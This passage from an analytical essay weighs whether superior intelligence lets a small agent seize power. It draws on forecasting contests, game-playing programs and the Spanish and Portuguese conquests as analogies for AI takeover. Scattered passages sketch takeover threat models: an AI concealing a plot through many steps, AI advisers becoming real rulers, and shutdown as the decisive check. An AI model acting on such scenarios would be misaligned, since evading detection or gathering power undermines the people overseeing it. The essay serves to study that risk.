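They also think long plans are hard to learn. If each step of a plan may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward at the end falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a system training by trial and error rarely learns what works. In politics, nobody can return to an earlier point and try something else, as a chess program can.

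A commenter objected that scientists make long plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. I think the argument can accommodate this correction if we measure a plan's horizon by how many unpredictable events intervene, not by years. Mathematics doesn't change while someone works on it, so a plan for a proof can run for decades, while a plan that depends on what rival governments do may be out of date within days.

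Another commenter pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range plan that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all such plans. But the AI also has to recognise the plan in advance, and intelligence may not help with that, just as it doesn't help anyone pick a winning lottery ticket.

### Steering what nobody can forecast

An agent may not need to forecast a system to control it. A person can keep a broom upright on one palm by constantly correcting it, even though nobody can predict where the hand will be in 30 seconds.

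A small model shows how large the difference can be. Let $x_t$ be how far something has strayed from where an agent wants it, in millimetres. Each second the error doubles, the agent applies a correction $u_t$, and a random push $w_t$ of at most one millimetre arrives:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

Without corrections, an error of one millimetre grows to more than a kilometre within 20 seconds, even if there are no further pushes. If the agent measures the error each second and chooses $u_t = -2x_t$, the correction cancels the doubling, so $x_{t+1} = w_t$. The error then never exceeds one millimetre, although the agent cannot predict the pushes.

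But the agent has to see the error, respond before it grows and act strongly enough to correct it. People can't steer the weather because they have no means powerful enough to change its course. An AI trying to steer a country's politics would also face opponents, some of whom it might not know about. This reply therefore answers the point about prediction but not the one about resources.

The reader who brought up Alexander also replied to Hoel that you don't have to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. An agent can save money, make friends, keep backups and avoid commitments without knowing what will happen in the next decade. But people can do all this too. If the best long-term plans are simple ones, a superintelligence gains little from being better at making them. Its advantage would have to come from carrying out each step a little better, many times over.

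### One round or many

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* relies on small advantages of this kind and predicts that they would disempower people fairly quickly.

Small advantages do add up, as the earlier example of a 55% chance per round showed. In general, if one side wins each of $n$ independent rounds with probability $p$, and $n$ is odd, its chance of winning most of them is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

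The middle column of the table gives this chance for $p = 0.55$. For the last column, I assume a one-in-five chance that the favourite has an undiscovered weakness, which would reduce its chance of winning to 45% in every round.

| Rounds | Chance of winning most, at 55% per round | The same, with one chance in five of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 53% |
| 11 | 63% | 58% |
| 101 | 84% | 71% |
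| 1,001 | 99.9% | 80% |

Over 1,001 rounds, bad luck has almost no effect on the result, but the possible weakness would affect every round, so more rounds can't raise the favourite's chance of winning above 80%. The Go program KataGo had a weakness of this kind, and attackers would have kept beating it even over a thousand games.

The calculation also lets a side that is losing carry on to the next round, which a side with few resources may not be able to do. Suppose an AI bets one unit per round against an opponent with practically unlimited funds, again winning 55% of the time. If it starts with $m$ units, its chance of never going broke is

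$$1 - \left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^m.$$

Suppose an AI repeatedly bets one unit at even odds against an opponent with a million units, and wins each bet with a probability of 55%. Its chance of taking everything is 18% if it starts with one unit and 87% if it starts with ten. A slight advantage can therefore overcome an enormous difference in wealth, provided the AI survives a few early losses and its opponent keeps accepting small bets. But the AI gains only a tenth of a unit per round on average, so winning a million units would take about ten million rounds.

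In some contests, one side has to win every round while the other has to win only once, so having many rounds favours the second side. If an AI has to hide a plot from humans through 100 steps, with a 99% chance of escaping notice at each, it has only a 37% chance of never being caught. Many rounds favour the AI instead if it needs only one success and failed attempts do it no harm. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

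Stock trading is about as close as real life comes to a contest of many independent rounds. Competition for customers or recruits is similar, and so are probing attacks on computer systems when the attacker can try again. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) found that an AI from the startup Samaya forecast company earnings better than Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. If the forecasts had been independent even bets, the chance of doing so well would have been about one in 84,000. They weren't quite even or independent, since companies usually earn more than analysts estimate and a good quarter lifts many companies at once. But an AI that could do this every quarter would have a valuable advantage.

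One round decides a conflict when a single event changes who can keep competing. A surprise attack may do this, as may a decision to shut the AI down or the discovery of what it is doing. Wars often include both decisive events and periods when small gains accumulate, so it matters whether the weaker side can bring about a decisive event before the stronger side's gains add up.

### Games with hidden information

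Poker combines chance with hidden information, and programs still beat the best players at it. In January 2017 Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four top professionals and won decisively. They played so many hands because a single hand is almost no evidence of which side is better.

Libratus aimed for a strategy that nobody could beat on average, without knowing its opponents' cards or trying to predict their next moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a simple strategy of this kind is to choose each option at random a third of the time. Anyone with a die can do it, and even a superintelligence could then expect only to break even. Randomness can protect a weaker player who knows when to use it. But in poker, the right probabilities are so hard to work out that the stronger player gets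 most of the benefit.

StarCraft adds time pressure. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar, with limits on how fast it could act, was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, which is still well short of what engines have done in chess. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a player needs allies and may be betrayed by them. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games in 2022, and its average score was more than twice that of its human opponents.

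Computers took longer to master the board game Stratego, in which each player has 40 pieces and hides their identities from the opponent. Expensive attempts had failed to match the best humans, but in November 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues announced a program that played far better than any human and had cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

These results count against Hoel's suggestion that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex. Hidden information and chance make each decision less certain, but a better player can still make better decisions on average. However, the programs had equal starts, fixed rules and enormous numbers of practice games, so the results don't test his argument about unequal starts.

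### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests skill under conditions more like the real world's, because nobody can practise next year's elections repeatedly. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for people and AI systems. In the summer of 2025, one of the site's own AI forecasters came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

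The speed of this progress surprised people who knew the field well. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, whose system came third in the spring Cup, and thinks AI is close to the top human level.

Winning a large contest takes luck as well as skill, so comparing teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

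| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about three points, so either the professionals or the bots could have been five or six points better. The sample is large enough to show that the 20-point gap of 2025 has mostly gone. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

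Results on ForecastBench, another test, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

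Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects some systems of copying market prices, because forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. These are good reasons to doubt parity on ForecastBench, but they apply less to Wilson's comparison, in which professionals answered the same current questions as the bots.

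A tie after such fast progress could mean that the bots have reached a ceiling near the human level, or that they are still improving and will soon pass the humans. In chess, Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and Kasparov drew one with Deep Junior in 2003, but the programs kept improving until no human could compete. Chess, however, doesn't have the chaos that might create a ceiling in forecasting.

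Scores alone can't show how close forecasters are to the best possible performance. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, explains that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so contests can only rank forecasters against one another. We don't know how well a perfect forecaster would have done on Wilson's questions. Teams have beaten individuals, so individual forecasters have been below the ceiling. If the bots stayed level with the professionals for several years while AI improved at everything else, that would be decent evidence that both were near the ceiling, but two seasons are too few to tell.

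The contests also do little to test the horizon argument, because their questions resolve soon. Those in *FutureEval Spring Results* concerned events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Barak and Edelman expect skill to help with forecasts this short and its advantage to fade for forecasts years ahead, so a bot that predicts quarterly deliveries well doesn't contradict them.

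To plan, an agent also needs to forecast what would happen if it took each possible action, which is harder than predicting what will happen anyway. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions about a year ago, and that experts think they remain behind the top superforecasters. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, as often as they like. They could also compare forecasts for ten turns ahead with forecasts for a hundred to measure how quickly a better forecaster's advantage disappears.

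## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

Unlike players in forecasting contests and most strategy games, the conquerors of the early 1500s did not start on equal terms with their opponents. A few hundred Spaniards attacked each of the two largest empires in the Americas, and Spain ended up ruling both. A Portuguese force of about a thousand took several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo bases his argument about AI takeover on these three cases. He wrote it from Wikipedia articles, and historians' accounts support the outline but differ on some important details.

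### Mexico

Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. His licence let him explore and bring back captives to work in Cuba, but not conquer anything, as McCaa (1994) explains in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*. He marched toward Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztecs, which had more than 200,000 people. On the way he fought some of the local peoples and allied with others. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him.

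In April 1520 a second Spanish force, twice the size of the first, landed with orders to arrest Cortés. He left 200 men in the capital, surprised the newcomers and recruited the survivors. By the time he got back, the city was rising against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died, and on the night of 30 June the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out and nearly destroyed them. Those who escaped took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, where one of the rulers had sided with Cortés the year before.

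Cortés began the final assault in May 1521. By then, according to Kokotajlo, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the Aztec side. On these figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. We can't tell which army was larger, because the estimates allow anything from five to two in Cortés's favour to almost four to one against him. The 500 men who landed never defeated the whole Aztec army by themselves, although Spain ended up with the empire.

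### Peru

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. He let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised peace, gifts and useful information. Pizarro ambushed him, killed his attendants and took him prisoner, and Atahualpa's other forces in the area backed away. For months Pizarro gave orders through his captive. He executed Atahualpa in 1533 and took the capital, Cuzco, with help from some Inca generals.

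The Spaniards then ruled through an Inca prince, Manco, until he escaped and led a revolt. Manco's forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and did not gain complete control until 1572.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attacks the idea that the Spaniards finished their conquests quickly. Dyck (2024) finds the same correction in several of the eight recent histories reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. Pizarro's ambush gave him a very strong position, but it wasn't a takeover, and the Spaniards could still have lost that position several years later.

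### The Indian Ocean

Portuguese ships first reached India in 1498. In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king make a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of its trade. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had carried out the plan by 1513.

The Portuguese captured Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515 (De Jesus, 2021, *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*), but Albuquerque's attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513. The Portuguese never excluded other traders. According to Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy*, they made merchants buy passes and threatened to plunder or sink any ship without one, but they had too few ships to enforce this across a whole ocean. The scheme was still extremely profitable, and in 1518 the king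 earned more from spices than from all of Portugal.

The Portuguese records also show how careful we should be with troop numbers. In 1504 a small garrison defended the port of Cochin against the ruler of Calicut. Some chroniclers wrote of 80,000 attackers and as few as a hundred Portuguese, or 800 to one. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most and the Portuguese at about 130, helped by a small local army. That is less than 40 to one, even without counting the local army. The winners also wrote most of the early accounts of Mexico and Peru, so the troop numbers in those accounts need the same care.

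### What Kokotajlo infers, and against whom

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly in spite of four disadvantages:

1. It has a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power.
2. Its technology and its diplomatic and strategic cunning are better than its opponents', but not by much.
3. It knows very little about the region when it begins.
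4. Its members are quarrelling with one another.

The fourth is easy to overlook. Cortés had to defeat the army that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought each other during their conquest. Albuquerque took Melaka against the orders of a rival commander and eventually lost his post to rivals at home.

In a comment on the essay, Kokotajlo says he was answering people such as Katja Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. As he summarises their view, an agent needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world, so it must either start out as strong as a major country or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. In a related argument, which he calls "the China argument", China is far more capable than any individual and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be far more capable than the most powerful human to do it.

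Mexico is a good counterexample to the idea that an agent must start with great power, but a less clear one to the idea that it must grow quickly. Cortés's army grew from 500 to at least 81,000 in 25 months, doubling about every three and a half months on average. Most of those soldiers belonged to existing armies that changed sides or joined the war for their own reasons, and Cortés didn't raise, feed or train them. Asking only whether an AI could build factories and weapons faster than the rest of the world leaves out this kind of growth.

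Kokotajlo develops the point in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave in June 2020. He describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to defeat all opponents at once. In the discussion afterwards, he said that from a list of the conquerors' assets alone, he would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they took empires about 10,000 times their size.

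One commenter replied that conquest may spread more like an epidemic, so that its final extent depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. A simple model shows why. Suppose that each success multiplies a conqueror's following by $r$. Growing from $m$ followers to $M$ then takes

$$n = \frac{\log(M/m)}{\log r}$$

successes. If $r$ is 2, growing from 500 to 80,000 takes between seven and eight successes, and growing to 800,000 takes only three or four more. The enormous difference in size between Cortés's party and the Aztec empire therefore tells us little about how much better his party was. What mattered was whether $r$ stayed above one. It fell far below one on 30 June 1520, and if Tlaxcala had refused to take the survivors in, the process would probably have ended there.

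### Weapons and horses

Kokotajlo accepts that the Spaniards won partly because of their technology, but he doesn't think their lead was overwhelming. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many of them gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

A reader of the essay replied by quoting a military historian who puts native American military technology "thousands of years behind" that of comparable societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. The historian is thinking of horses, steel and disciplined formations more than guns. These were all old, and a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. De Jesus notes that the late John Guilmartin, another military historian, thought the Spaniards could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder.

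Restall is more sceptical about weapons in general. He grants that they mattered to some extent. But according to SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, he calls the theory that they explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth". Scholars who no longer wanted to say that Spain had the superior civilisation could say instead that it had better weapons. A reviewer for Times Higher Education, in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, thought this argument was weaker than his account of native responses to the invasion.

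Opponents also adapted. According to Dyck, R. Alan Covey's history of the conquest of Peru describes the Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. This suggests that part of the Spaniards' advantage was surprise, which would have worn off if the Incas had survived the first few years as a united empire.

On 30 June the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city, even though he had Tlaxcalan auxiliaries and more Spaniards than when he landed. Horses and steel seem to have made a small party hard to destroy in the open, so it survived long enough to find allies and was worth having as an ally. That was a large advantage, but it was not enough to conquer an empire unaided.

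### Experience and hostages

Kokotajlo tries to separate weapons from skill by imagining that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. The warriors would have known the country much better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. He infers that the Spaniards had some advantage besides equipment, and guesses that it was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he attributes to experience.

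Historians support the part of the argument about experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, which Dyck, following Giovanna Montenegro, describes as "a site for experimental conquest and colonization". Sharman traces the Portuguese system in Asia to Venetian and Genoese models and to what the Portuguese had learned in North Africa, Guinea and the Atlantic islands. Pizarro was in the Americas when Cortés captured Moctezuma, and thirteen years later he did much the same to the Inca ruler. The Aztecs and Incas had fought and deceived many enemies, but they had never dealt with strangers like the Spaniards.

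The thought experiment is less convincing about cunning, because the 500 warriors would have lacked some advantages that had nothing to do with skill. They would already have belonged to one side in the region's quarrels, so their neighbours might not have trusted them. They also could not have claimed to speak for a great king across the sea who would soon send more soldiers, a claim Kokotajlo himself lists among the conquerors' advantages. Cortés's claim was partly a bluff, since the next soldiers to arrive had come to arrest him.

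Taking the ruler hostage worked much better in Peru than in Mexico. In Peru it paralysed the emperor's army for months, and the Spaniards never entirely lost the advantage. In Mexico it gave Cortés control of the capital for a while, but the Aztecs chose a new ruler, Moctezuma's brother Cuitlahuac, who led them in expelling the Spaniards. Seizing a ruler helps only as long as his subjects keep obeying him. It also requires getting close to him, and both emperors let the Spaniards do so because they badly misjudged them.

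### Whose war was it?

The histories differ most from the popular story over who did the fighting. Restall shows that native and black fighters vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Native people saw the conquest as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Dyck reports that Restall has since criticised his own phrase "native allies" because in many cases local leaders sought out the alliance.

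Stefan Rinke's recent history of Tenochtitlan's fall, also among the books Dyck reviews, treats the city's fall as the culmination of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico. The Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they found them useful against the Aztecs. Interpreters, porters and scouts also help to explain how Cortés could succeed despite starting with almost no knowledge of the country. His interpreter Malintzin and his allies knew a great deal about it.

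All this makes it misleading to ask how 500 men beat an empire, as Dyck says scholars have done for most of five centuries. But it doesn't refute Kokotajlo's argument, because he raises a good question. The Spaniards were divided too, so why didn't some ambitious local ruler play one group of them off against another and end up in control?

Kokotajlo thinks the answer is partly cunning but mostly other things, which he doesn't name. Geography is probably one. A Tlaxcalan ruler could ally with Cortés against the governor of Cuba, but could not send an army to Cuba, let alone Spain. The Spaniards could lose an expedition and send another, while the people of Mexico were fighting at home. The takeover was also gradual, which made it hard to recognize. For years after the conquest, the Spaniards left most local rulers in place and collected tribute much as the Aztecs had, so an ally might reasonably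 have thought that one overlord had replaced another. According to Rinke, some groups were briefly better off. By the time the Spaniards had broken their treaties and taken fuller control, the native population had collapsed.

In Peru the ruling family itself was divided. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, so Pizarro could find support among the losing side. Provinces that the Incas had conquered were also rebelling. Pizarro therefore had potential allies from the start, and he needed them, because 168 men could not have occupied an empire that stretched from Colombia to Chile.

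### Did smallpox do most of the work?

Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the critique of AI risk analogies, raised the most important objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay. Drawing on Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, he argued that the American empires fell mainly because of European diseases, and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. He cited estimates that disease eventually killed 90 to 95% of the native population. He also thought smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and caused the civil war. He said that if he was right, the conquests should make us worry about an AI that engineers a pandemic, which is a different argument from Kokotajlo's.

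Kokotajlo replied that disease had played no part in Albuquerque's victories. Even if smallpox had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, he argued, the conquerors would still have taken on opponents 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times, which was nearly as surprising.

Barnett answered that a society keeps less than a tenth of its strength when nine in ten of its people die, because its chain of command breaks down, many survivors are ill or blind, and nobody can tend the crops. He could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid under those conditions. Another commenter said Kokotajlo assumed that a civilisation that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power, while Barnett assumed it loses something like 99.9%.

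But the Aztecs lost nine tenths of their people over a period that continued long after Tenochtitlan fell. McCaa studied the smallpox epidemic of 1520 using Spanish accounts and annals in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. He found that smallpox was several times deadlier in Mexico than in Europe, and that another historian, Francis Brooks, had misread sources in calling the outbreak mild. He thinks a precise death rate can't be established, but he puts it below one half and mentions a fifth, a quarter and a third as possible rates.

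If disease killed a third of the Aztecs and a third of their native enemies, the two groups would have kept the same relative strength. The Spaniards, most of whom were immune, would have become a larger share of the army fighting the Aztecs, but they were still only about 1% of it. The deaths of ordinary soldiers therefore can't have changed the balance of numbers very much.

The deaths of rulers mattered more. Smallpox killed Cuitlahuac after only 80 days as ruler. A new Aztec ruler normally raided the subject towns to enforce their obedience, and McCaa writes that Cuitlahuac's young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no chance to do so before Cortés began winning those towns over one at a time. Cortés also told the Spanish king in a letter that many local chiefs were dying and that their people wanted Cortés to appoint the replacements. He was trying to justify his conduct, so he may have exaggerated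 their enthusiasm. Still, the epidemic helped him a lot by letting him choose local rulers. It also killed some of his allies, including the Tlaxcalan ruler Maxixcatzin.

The order of events supports both sides. Smallpox landed with the force that came to arrest Cortés, which also supplied him with recruits, and it didn't reach Tenochtitlan until September or October 1520. By then Cortés had already won Tlaxcala's support, captured Moctezuma and run the city for months, so disease can't explain those successes. But his one attempt to hold the capital before the epidemic ended in his worst defeat, and he succeeded when he tried again after it. He also had many more allies the second time, and 13 boats for fighting on the lake, so we can't attribute the whole difference to smallpox.

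The evidence from Peru is thinner. In 2026 researchers reported finding smallpox DNA in two of 13 people from an Inca-period cemetery in northern Chile, the first direct genetic evidence that the disease was present in the region. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas*, the burials date from between the late 15th and early 17th centuries, so they can't show whether the virus arrived before Pizarro. CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* reports that specialists still disagree about when smallpox came and how severe it was. The emperor Huayna Capac died of a disease in 1527, and nobody knows whether it was smallpox. His eldest son died soon afterwards, which left the throne in dispute, and the civil war that followed helped Pizarro whatever the disease was.

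Kokotajlo added the caveat about "chaos & disruption" in response to Barnett's objection, then withdrew it. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that the criticism about disease seemed "to have been pretty wrong". That dismisses the criticism too strongly. Restall attributes the conquest to a combination of five factors, and epidemic disease comes first, according to SuperSummary. Kokotajlo is right that the 90% figure doesn't apply to 1521 and that Cortés had made a lot of progress before the epidemic. But Cortés didn't win until after it, and Pizarro arrived just after a war of succession. We have no case of conquerors like these defeating a large American empire that was healthy and at peace.

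His better reply, which he also made to Barnett, is that such disruption is common. Most centuries have civil wars and resentful provinces. So the caveat should probably stay, but it may exclude fewer periods than it seems to.

### Why the Portuguese case matters

The Portuguese case is Kokotajlo's main evidence that a small force can conquer without the help of an epidemic. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had long been in contact with Europe and shared its diseases. They also had gunpowder, and in several battles Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. If he still won a great deal with a thousand men, smallpox can't explain such conquests in general.

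Professional historians accept the victories, but their explanations weaken the comparison. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late 18th century. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, their supremacy at sea and their deference to strong states in Asia and Africa. In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, he also stresses their ability to find local allies. The Portuguese could hold coastal forts in Asia partly because they didn't threaten the large empires inland.

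Europeans did have a lead at sea. Sharman attributes it to ships with cannons that could sink other ships, stronger hulls and better rigging for sailing into the wind. They could stay out of reach and fire at the waterline. But he thinks Europeans won control of the eastern seas mostly because the great land powers did not want it. China sent expeditions of up to 26,000 men as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, then stopped. One ruler in Gujarat, in western India, said that wars at sea were "merchants' affairs" and didn't concern the prestige of kings.

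The Portuguese were much weaker away from their ships. At Broach in 1547, the governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men and faced some 5,000 under the sultan of Gujarat. The sultan's troops retreated to draw the Portuguese inland. Castro saw the trap and pulled his men back to the river, and the sultan declined to fight him there. According to De Jesus, both commanders knew the Portuguese would lose their advantage once they left their boats. That advantage had limits even at sea, where a Chinese fleet had routed a Portuguese one in 1522.

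De Jesus considers a comparison with Cortés and Pizarro "of little value", because the settings were so different and the Spaniards led private expeditions while the Portuguese served the crown. This objection to Kokotajlo only partly succeeds. Kokotajlo needs varied cases, since a factor that was absent from one success can't be necessary for every success. But the cases also differ in other ways, and those differences can make up for the missing factor. Albuquerque had no epidemic to help him, but he also attempted much less than Cortés, taking only ports that he could supply and defend by sea. His career therefore shows that a small force can take valuable positions from much larger opponents without an epidemic, but not that Cortés could have taken Mexico without one.

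The African evidence supports the same conclusion. Barnett noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, when they had quinine against malaria. Kokotajlo replied that this helped his argument, because disease had protected the Africans and the conquerors' skills had not failed. But Sharman finds that until the late 1700s, Europeans had no significant general superiority on land over African opponents either. African rulers called themselves "lords of the land" and the Europeans "masters of water". So before then, Europeans may have been unable to conquer these places even without malaria.

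### What the conquests have to do with intelligence

Nobody in this debate thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese were born cleverer than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo says one small region could hardly have produced so many exceptional commanders at once. Pizarro couldn't read, and Rinke calls Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor nobles who went to the Americas to make their fortunes.

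The Spanish and Portuguese differed from their opponents in their tools and knowledge, but also in their aims, which may have mattered just as much. The Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down Tenochtitlan and Cortés wanted the whole country, so they could help each other for two years. Asian emperors were interested in land rather than the sea lanes the Portuguese wanted. In both cases, the newcomers gained a lot because they wanted something the people around them weren't guarding.

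Experience counts as skill, and the conquerors probably had somewhat more of it. To apply this to AI, we have to assume that greater intelligence can do what greater experience did for them. Kokotajlo makes this assumption openly, with a "perhaps". It is partly plausible, because an AI can read every surviving account of these conquests, and a good reasoner can learn from other people's experience. Human governments can read the accounts too, which gives them a warning Atahualpa didn't have, but people have as little experience of a hostile superintelligence as the Aztecs had of Spaniards.

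Kokotajlo adds that if he is wrong, and the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is "even stronger", because an AI would then need even less. This doesn't follow. If cunning didn't win the wars, something else did, such as horses, immunity or the hatred that other cities felt for Tenochtitlan. An AI would then need the same thing or a substitute, and cleverness might not provide either. The less the conquests depended on skill, the less we can learn from them about what a more skilful agent would do. Barnett made essentially this point when he told Kokotajlo that he had to identify the true causes before using the cases to argue about AI.

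The conquests are more informative about how an AI might gain power. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. Something similar happened to the Tlaxcalans, who defeated Tenochtitlan alongside the Spaniards and then came under Spanish rule in New Spain.

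### The conditions for conquest from a small base

Small parties have gained control of vastly larger societies, so anyone who says that it can't happen is wrong. By the lower-bound inference, an agent at least as able could do the same in conditions at least as good, and these were the conditions:

| Condition | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local partners | Tens of thousands of warriors | Inca generals and rival factions | Some port cities, such as Cochin |
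| A military advantage that opponents couldn't quickly match | Steel and horses | Steel and horses | Ships and naval guns |
| Opponents who hadn't met this kind of attack | Yes | Yes | Partly: they knew guns, but not navies that sold protection to merchants |
| A home base that opponents couldn't attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ruler within reach | Yes, but his capture helped only for some months | Yes | Not needed |
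| A recent war of succession | No | Yes | Not needed |
| A new epidemic | Yes, before the final victory | Possibly | No |

The first four conditions held, at least partly, in all three cases, and the last three did not. Three successes can't prove that the first four are necessary, and we would need to study failed expeditions to find out how often they are enough. But those four conditions limit what we can learn about an AI from the conquests. Spain could send more ships whenever a party failed, and nobody in Mexico or Peru could stop them from leaving port. An AI whose opponents could find its computers and switch them off would be in a worse position than Cortés, however few men he had.

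## Campaigns that the stronger side lost

Mexico, Peru and the ports of the Indian Ocean are famous because the attackers won there, and adding more famous conquests doesn't remove that bias. The section on takeover in the January 2026 essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds the Normans, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks, the Manchu conquest of China, Genghis Khan and Bismarck to the Spaniards and Portuguese, and nearly everyone on the list won. A list of winners can't support the essay's claim that a smarter and better organised newcomer "typically" remakes its surroundings to suit itself, because it doesn't show how often such newcomers fail.

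Many of these winners had nearby rivals who failed. Two armies invaded England in the autumn of 1066, and the Norwegian one lost at Stamford Bridge less than three weeks before the Normans won at Hastings. The rebel leader Li Zicheng took Beijing in 1644, shortly before the Manchus did, but held it for only about six weeks. The essay mentions him only to explain how the Manchus got in. In 1919, communists in Berlin and Budapest tried to repeat the Bolsheviks' success, and both groups had lost by August. The essay also includes Napoleon, and treats the enormous coalition that removed him as a sign of his ability. That's reasonable, but he counts as a failure if the question is whether a superior strategist gets what he wants.

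The list is still useful because it shows several ways to take control from a small base. The Manchus entered China because a Ming general let them through the Great Wall to help him against the rebels. The East India Company acquired an army and the right to collect taxes while it was still a trading firm. People who design safeguards should ask whether an AI could do something similar.

To estimate how often such attempts succeed, a historian would have to choose which ones to count without considering how they ended. For example, the historian could count every armed expedition of at least 100 men that Spaniards sent to the American mainland between 1500 and 1550, including those that sank or starved before they fought anyone. The historian would also have to decide in advance what counts as success and when to judge it, since Cortés looked like a failure on 1 July 1520, the day after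 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital.

Adding a few hand-picked failures wouldn't produce a success rate either, because those cases would also be chosen for their outcomes. But failures from the same period can help show which conditions the famous conquerors depended on.

### Florida, Chile and Aden

Pánfilo de Narváez led an army to arrest Cortés in 1520 and lost to him. In 1527 he left Spain with about 600 people to conquer the Gulf coast, after promising investors riches like those of Mexico. Desertions and a hurricane had reduced the party to about 400 by the time it sailed for the mainland. It landed near Tampa Bay in April 1528, and Narváez took about 300 men inland, 40 of them on horseback, according to National Geographic's *He was shipwrecked in Texas in 1528*. He had nearly twice as many men as Pizarro took into Inca territory and more than twice as many horses as Cortés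 landed with.

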